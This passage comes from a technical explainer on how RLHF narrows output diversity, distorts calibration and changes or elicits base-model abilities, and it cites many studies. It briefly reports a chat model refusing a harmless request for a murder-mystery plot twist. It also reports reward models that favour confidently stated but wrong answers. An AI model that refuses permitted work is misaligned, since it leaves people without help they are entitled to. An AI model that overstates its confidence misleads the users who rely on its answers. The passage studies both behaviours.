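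π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(quality(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal quality, training therefore raises each probability to the power γ, which favours the answers that were already most likely. The table shows this for four equally good jokes that start with unequal probabilities, using a made-up α of 0.5. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which would be 4 if all four jokes were equally likely.

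| β | γ | Shares of the four jokes | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 47%, 31%, 17%, 6% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 53%, 30%, 13%, 3% | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 84%, 15%, 1%, 0.02% | 1.6 |

To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be for better writing. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response, so 0.57 can't be put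 directly into the formula's exponent.

Narrowing can happen without typicality bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, shows that the standard objective tends to have a concentrated target distribution when β is small or when all correct answers earn the same reward. In the second case, a correct answer that the reference model rarely gave stays rare.

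A real policy may end up even narrower, because it can't always reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for pass-or-fail rewards. As an invented example, suppose a model can learn either a varied policy that is right 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5, or a repetitive one that is always right, with a divergence of 2. The varied policy has the higher objective when β = 0.1 (0.90 against 0.80), but the repetitive one does when β = 0.01 (0.98 against 0.945).

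### Which stage narrows the output

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at β = 0.05. Comparing the model before and after PPO isolates the effect of the RLHF step. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had been trained on. In a separate instruction-following test, RLHF's advantage over SFT was largest on the requests least like the training data.

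But RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike. The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found much less variety in both wording and meaning after RLHF. The paper gives exact figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the score for varied wording fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and the score for varied meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before.

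Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty, which should preserve variety, reduced it further and also lowered quality. They don't explain why. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

Later studies that measured every stage found that SFT often causes more of the loss. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models continue poems. Variety of meaning fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT, and DPO then nearly halved it to 10.8%, a smaller drop in percentage points.

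*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did the same for three versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mostly used checkable rewards, so DPO is the step that trains on preferences. Changes are given as percentages of the base model's variety of meaning.

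| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its steep loss of variety during SFT. DPO then had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety until DPO. A developer who compared only the base and final models would see almost the same loss in both versions and could easily attribute it to the wrong stage.

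Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking three measures during training: the entropy of the responses, their share of unique word sequences and the spread of their rewards. If all three fall, the output is collapsing. Karouzos and colleagues' result suggests adding a measure of meaning, because the share of unique word sequences can rise while the stories become more alike.

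### Sameness between models

Models from different companies also give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 100 open-ended requests from real users and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

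These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers to one request would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but describe it as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline and found that 20–32% of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after accounting for this baseline. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

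Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described the responses as forming two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the responses still varied little. Metaphors for time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested.

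Neither study shows that RLHF caused the sameness, because both tested finished models without also testing their base models. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of people in experiments, where the models need to reproduce human variety and mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict real participants. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 people and nearly 26 million responses. They scored each model by the probability it gave to each response that a participant actually made.

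Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families outperformed their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These differences are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at prediction.

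More deterministic output explains only part of the loss. Post-training must also have changed which response each model gave the highest probability, because that response matched people's choices less often than before. If post-training had only concentrated probability on the response that was already most likely, the match rate would have stayed the same. Giving the model a participant's age, education and other details hardly helped.

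This study compares only the first and last models, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from RLHF. The loss also isn't inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from part of the dataset, predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did, even in experiments left out of its training.

### When narrowing is an improvement

Most people who ask for the boiling point of water want the same answer every time. For questions like this, removing variety can make a model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Suppose the right answer is A for 70% of a set of questions and B for the rest, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, its accuracy rises to 70%.

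A base model's variety includes many mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct programs, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable conditions. The less varied stories may still suit an individual reader, since an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

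Narrowing does more harm when the user needs several independent attempts. Taking the most frequent of 16 sampled answers, a common technique, raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its mistakes also tended to repeat. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the technique made every model less accurate because the misconception was often the most frequent answer. On questions about values, narrowing can also remove viewpoints. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, which includes contested topics, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell which viewpoints had disappeared.

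### Getting variety back

The easiest way to get more variety is to ask for it in the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model to write five responses and state a probability for each. The researchers argue that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

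One model was asked three times, in the normal way, for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and each time it wrote about a partner named Elara who had vanished, leaving a cold side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song. Across creative tasks, the method increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On the Tülu 3 poems, variety after DPO stayed at about 30% with verbalized sampling but was 10.8% with ordinary requests.

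Verbalized sampling may not need the stated probabilities to increase variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions GPT-4o could cover in up to 100 attempts. When the instruction was in the prompt, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8%, and also asking for probabilities lowered that to 87.2%. When the instruction was in the system prompt, coverage was 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them.

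Asking for several responses uses extra tokens when the user needs only one, and it can lower quality, although Zhang and colleagues found that the drop was smaller for larger models. The method is most useful when someone will use the whole set. For example, they generated 1,000 mathematics questions with each prompting method and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Questions from ordinary requests lowered average test accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while questions from the basic version of verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

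Other remedies change the training:

- **Broader SFT data.** Karouzos and colleagues advise using more than one or two teacher models. In their results this delayed the loss, but the final models were about equally narrow.
- **Skipping SFT and DPO.** The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think.
- **A different objective.** GX-Chen et al. change the objective so that its target covers all the high-reward answers, and report more variety with no loss of quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so a good answer earns more while it is rare. For open-ended text, someone has to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

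### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
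| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group: (100 × 20 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 10)/200 = 12 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last.

Low calibration error isn't enough to make confidence useful. This model got 136 of the 200 questions right, or 68%. If it had reported 68% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

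Confidence can mean the probability the model gives to an answer's tokens, or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The two can differ. For example, a model can give an answer's tokens a probability of 99% but write "I'm 60% sure."

### Token probabilities before and after RLHF

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities. In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if each right answer earns a reward of 1, the model gets the highest average reward by always saying A. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 99%. This makes its answers more reliable, but A is still right only 70% of the time, so the probability is no longer a good measure of confidence.

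The best-known example of lost calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. GPT-4's probabilities were still useful, though. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right on 93% of answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% at similar confidence.

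*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral 7B with one version trained by SFT and another trained by SFT and then DPO, to separate the effects of the stages. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't.

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes were better calibrated than their base models, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, on all three confidence measures it used. The study compares only the base and final models, so other parts of post-training could have outweighed any damage from the preference step. A developer therefore has to measure each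 model's calibration rather than assume that RLHF has made it worse.

If RLHF has only made a model's probabilities more extreme, a developer can largely correct them afterwards with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If training cubed the odds between two answers, turning 70% into 93%, T = 3 restores the 70%. Developers normally choose T using questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses the confidence of a base model, which needn't be the one the developer started from. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO, the error fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. Temperature scaling doesn't correct any answers, because the model's first choice stays the same.

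### Confidence put into words

Most users never see token probabilities, so the wording of an answer matters more to them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. It compared two SFT models with versions further trained with PPO or DPO, which isolates the effect of the preference step. The SFT models used a range of ratings, while the RLHF models gave mostly high ones.

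To find out why, they attached random confidence ratings to the responses in RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even when the response was bad. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in five reward models, which penalized hedging. Such biases don't always show up in the policy. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, RLHF barely changed stated confidence until they added a length penalty, perhaps because their starting model had already been through post-training.

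Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on copies of responses with high and low confidence ratings attached. The model learns to score the chosen response higher when its confidence rating is high, and the rejected response higher when its rating is low. PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

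The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score of the response with its confidence rating removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. The policy therefore does best by being confident only when its response is better than average.

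Neither method needs extra correct answers from people, but both treat the existing preferences or scores as the standard of quality. If a persuasive wrong answer scores well, the policy learns to be confident about it. With PPO-C, the policy could also learn to sound confident on whichever kinds of question happen to score high, because m averages over different prompts and a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. Where a program or an answer key can check the answers, the developer can avoid both problems by rewarding stated confidence according to whether the answer was right.

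## Telling what RLHF changed from what the base model could already do

RLHF changes what a model usually writes, which can differ greatly from what it is able to write. A model that refuses or rambles may still be able to answer, and a model that answers smoothly after RLHF may already have had the ability before it. A safety tester who takes a refusal as proof that the model can't answer will underestimate what it can do for someone who gets past the refusal. A developer who credits RLHF with a skill that came from pretraining may buy more comparisons when the model needs better pretraining data.

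GPT-3 could already answer questions about code, and the training that produced InstructGPT mostly made that ability dependable. Ouyang and colleagues showed both models a short program for computing binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in it was for. In the outputs they compared, GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam paper, while InstructGPT explained what the list stored. But GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts, and code made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, so judging from those two outputs alone would exaggerate what training added.

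Researchers use the term elicitation when training brings out an ability the base model already had, as opposed to creating a new one. Several tests help distinguish the two, but most published results concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF alone.

### Comparing checkpoints

The simplest test compares a model just before and just after the RLHF stage, on the same prompts. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline in 73.4% of comparisons. Both models had been through SFT, so this figure is a much better estimate of what RLHF added than InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3. Comparing checkpoints also shows which stage introduced a habit. For example, OLMo 3.1's frequent use of "serendipity" turned out to come from SFT. These comparisons can't show whether the earlier model would have written the winning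 answers with a better prompt or more attempts.

Developers publish few intermediate checkpoints, and the published ones often differ in several ways at once. To avoid this, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 small models from scratch and varied one stage at a time. In one experiment, they gave models with 1 billion parameters the same SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples. A model trained only on general web text before SFT then scored 6% on school mathematics, while one also trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, with some general text mixed in, scored 21%. The benefit of SFT therefore depended on the model's earlier training data.

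### Prompting the base model with examples

If a base model can do what the finished model does after reading a few examples in its prompt, later training didn't create the ability. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how often the two models choose different tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside its top three were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed less as the answer went on.

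This suggests that the facts in the answers came from pretraining, but it makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is. At every position, the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 fall outside the base model's top three. If it gave each of those a 5% chance, it would make all 20 choices unaided about once in 10²⁶ tries. (Other good answers exist, of course, so this isn't its chance of answering well.)

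The stronger test has the base model write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, changes no weights and instead puts a general instruction and three fixed question-and-answer examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, before every request. AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Post-trained version |
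|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

These judges rated the base version of Llama 2 70B, prompted with three examples, as highly as the chat version that had gone through Meta's entire post-training. The prompted base model also avoided one of the chat model's side effects. It helped when a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, while the chat model refused.

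But Lin and colleagues wrote the three examples in the style of ChatGPT, with numbered points and a friendly summary, and supposed that ChatGPT had learned this structure from its reward model. The prompt therefore gave the base model a structure that an earlier RLHF run had found. The result shows that a base model can write in the style people prefer, but someone still had to find that style first. AI judges also tend to favor lists, which may have raised the scores. The URIAL models remained well behind OpenAI's on mathematics and code, and the researchers say such tasks may still need training.

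A failed prompt is harder to interpret. Even when OpenAI gave GPT-3 worked examples in its prompt, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time. GPT-3 may have lacked some ability, or the prompt could have been better.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

A small amount of SFT elicits more than a prompt can and adds little information of its own. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no RLHF. They took 750 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the rest from an existing dataset. On 300 new prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time.

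This led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here meaning SFT and RLHF) teaches it which format to use with people. LIMA's behaviour in conversation fits this well. None of its 1,000 training examples was a conversation, yet the model could hold one. Adding just 30 written dialogues made it far better at conversation, though 30 are hardly enough to teach that ability from nothing.

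The comparison with other assistants is weaker evidence. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 doesn't show that 1,000 examples can replace RLHF on the same model, because the two had different base models. The figure for GPT-4 also counts ties in LIMA's favour, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons. LIMA learned to refuse harmful requests, but not consistently. Its training data included 13 of them, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Training with a reward that penalises bad answers is one way to make refusals more consistent.

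### Success within many attempts

A base model may solve a problem only once in fifty tries, and a single try would make it seem incapable. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Take 100 invented problems and a round of RLVR. The groups below show how training might change the chance of success on each one.

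| Problems | p before training | p after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 90% |
| 20 | 2% | 50% |
| 20 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the formula over all 100 problems gives these results:

| Attempts (k) | Solved by the base model | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 55% |
| 16 | 61% | 72% |
| 64 | 79% | 72% |
| 256 | 90% | 72% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks far more capable than the base model, but with 256 attempts it looks less capable. There are also two problems that only the trained model can solve, which can't be seen from either total.

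Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) found this crossing repeatedly for RLVR, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. When they trained a model themselves, its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's didn't close the gap. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often without giving it new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k.

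One objection is that more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, though that is a small sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison on several benchmarks but counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. By this measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead, most clearly on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. But guessing can't fully explain the crossing, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a lucky guess almost never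 passes a full set of tests.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@256 falls but interpret the fall differently. RLVR typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is almost exactly 1. More training on it can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's output and make it lose solutions to other problems. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

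They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Chance could account for part of that. A model with a constant 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the problem would appear to become solvable in 24% of before-and-after comparisons even if the model learned nothing. The experiment with restricted training is better evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves, because it raised the total number of problems solved.

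The size and even the direction of the effect depend on k and on how long training lasts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that pass@256 stayed the same or fell slightly in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In Qi and colleagues' models, pass@16 got worse after four passes over the reinforcement-learning data, but models trained with reinforcement learning still solved more problems in 16 attempts than models trained with SFT alone (45.1% against 34.5% in one case).

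None of these experiments tests RLHF, because no program can check whether a reply to a nervous speaker is good. The nearest equivalent is best-of-n sampling. In the studies that Beirami and colleagues cite, it matched reinforcement learning's win rates using only responses from the model before reinforcement learning. So the earlier model could probably already produce most of what people prefer after RLHF.

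### Counting the bits

Prompts, small datasets and small changes to the weights all adapt a model, but "three examples" and "1,000 examples" aren't in the same units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

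The program can contain a prompt, data for fine-tuning or a small set of extra weights. The researchers compress any text in it with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Examples to which the model already gives high probability therefore take very few bits.

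With Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text) was enough to score 72.2% on school mathematics. Without any program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that.

The researchers also compared different stages of Olmo 3 7B. With random weights, no program they tried got above 1.1% on the mathematics test. The pretrained model could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the model performed near its best with 10,000 bits or fewer. The researchers interpret this to mean that pretraining makes a good score possible and post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

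Post-training did more than that for SmolLM3, a smaller open model, whose best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data for both models included training examples for this benchmark, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions. Each measured program length is also only an upper bound, because a shorter program might always exist. The study compared models before and after post-training as a whole, so RLHF's share is unknown.

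### Elicitation or creation

The best argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that adaptation often needs too little information to contain the skill. A course in school mathematics, for example, wouldn't fit in 545 bytes. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) gave OLMo 2 1B eight SFT examples with the right layout but wrong arithmetic, such as "655 + 115 = 26", and then ran RLVR on school mathematics. The model then solved 69.3% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 35.0% after RLVR without SFT, and eight false sums can't have taught it to reason. It solved only 60.7% when the SFT used thousands of correct solutions, but it also solved only 60.9% when the SFT used eight examples with correct sums, so a difference of that size may be mostly variation between runs.

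Lambert partly agrees. He has long described post-training as extracting potential from the base model, and cites a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed little besides the post-training. But he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its results on chat benchmarks, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. Reinforcement learning on math problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning, which raises its scores on many other reasoning tests.

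Lambert also argues from the growing scale of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. For DeepSeek R1 the share was about 5%, and by 2026 a single experiment on scaling reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for light recipes that specialise a model.

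The amount of computation used in training doesn't measure how much a model learned, since much of it is used to generate attempts. Lambert's best examples also come from RLVR, so they are weak evidence against the hypothesis as a description of RLHF. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute is partly about words. They read Lambert as expecting a superficially adapted model to reach its best score quickly, while their own definition is based on how many bits are needed to reach each score. A task can require few bits for scores up to 72% and very many for scores beyond 78%.

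Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to stop asking whether SFT or reinforcement learning creates abilities. What matters to them is a model's "accessible support", meaning everything it can produce in practice within a given budget of attempts, search and training. Training that makes some of those behaviours more common is elicitation, and training that adds to them is creation. They describe four cases:

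- The model already behaves this way reliably, and training stabilises it. Many changes in format and tone belong here.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling. Training can produce a dramatic jump in scores that is still elicitation.
- The behaviour lies behind a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling seldom gets there without search, planning or tools.
- The base model effectively can't produce it, and the information has to come from elsewhere.

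The second case follows from the formula for the optimal policy. A rare response overtakes a common one when

(reward of rare − reward of common) / β > log(probability of common / probability of rare).

If the rare response has a 1% chance and the common one 99%, the right-hand side is log 99, or 4.6. With a reward gap of 1, the rare response becomes more likely than the common one once β falls below 0.22. A small change in β can therefore make it look as if the model has suddenly gained a new skill.

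One problem with this definition is that the answer depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose it writes a certain kind of response once in 100,000 attempts, and that this response earns a reward 1 point higher than the alternatives. The chance of seeing it in 256 attempts is 0.26%, so it counts as out of reach. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 18% of the time. In theory, that increase is pure reweighting of responses the base model could already write, even though a real training run would probably never sample this one.

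RLHF in its usual form elicits existing abilities rather than adding new ones, since it reinforces only responses that the policy already writes. SFT on a stronger model's answers can add new abilities, because those answers contain things the model couldn't have written. Repeated rounds of RLHF might also do so, since each round starts from the responses that the previous round made common.

### The alignment tax

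RLHF can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Ouyang and colleagues called this the "alignment tax" when InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. They reduced the declines on all of these tests by mixing pretraining text into PPO, which barely lowered labellers' preference for the model's answers. With this change, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, but still trailed it on translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP.

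Raising the KL coefficient worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. The reward dropped considerably, and scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered. The KL penalty limits every change on the training prompts, including useful ones, while the pretraining text protects abilities that those prompts never exercise.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in average score across a set of general benchmarks,

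F = C(reference model) − C(policy).

Comparing against the reference model isolates the preference stage, because that model has already been through SFT. But an average can hide a serious loss in one ability. If three scores go from 60, 70 and 80 to 62, 71 and 68, the tax, measured as the average drop, is only 3 points, although the third score has fallen by 12. The average also leaves out costs that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, such as lost variety.

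SFT can weaken a model's existing abilities more than RLHF does. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which SFT on one collection of instructions cut LLaMA 13B's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8.

Evidence is mixed on how much RLHF itself now reduces a model's performance. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reviews work in which factual accuracy fell steadily as RLHF pushed harder for reward, and notes OpenAI's report that RLHF lowered GPT-4's exam results unless the company actively worked to prevent this. In the paper's own experiments, reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base versions, but those experiments tested the effect of reasoning training. Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 runs tested RLHF by itself on a small model, and accuracy fell only when they added a corrective length penalty.

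A model that scores lower on a task after RLHF may still have the ability. To check, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests giving the trained model a more careful prompt or a few worked examples. If the ability returns, training had suppressed it, and if even many examples don't help, the model has probably forgotten it. The guide also treats complete failure on a task the base model can do as a sign of forgetting, but that check isn't enough by itself, since a model that has learned to refuse would fail in the same way. Different preference data may be enough to undo suppression, while forgetting calls for training on the lost material again.

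### When the base model isn't raw

All these tests rely on the base model to show what pretraining alone can do, which by 2026 it often doesn't. Many developers end pretraining with "mid-training" on selected material, which can include worked solutions and instructions with answers. After this stage, a model may answer questions politely before any official post-training.

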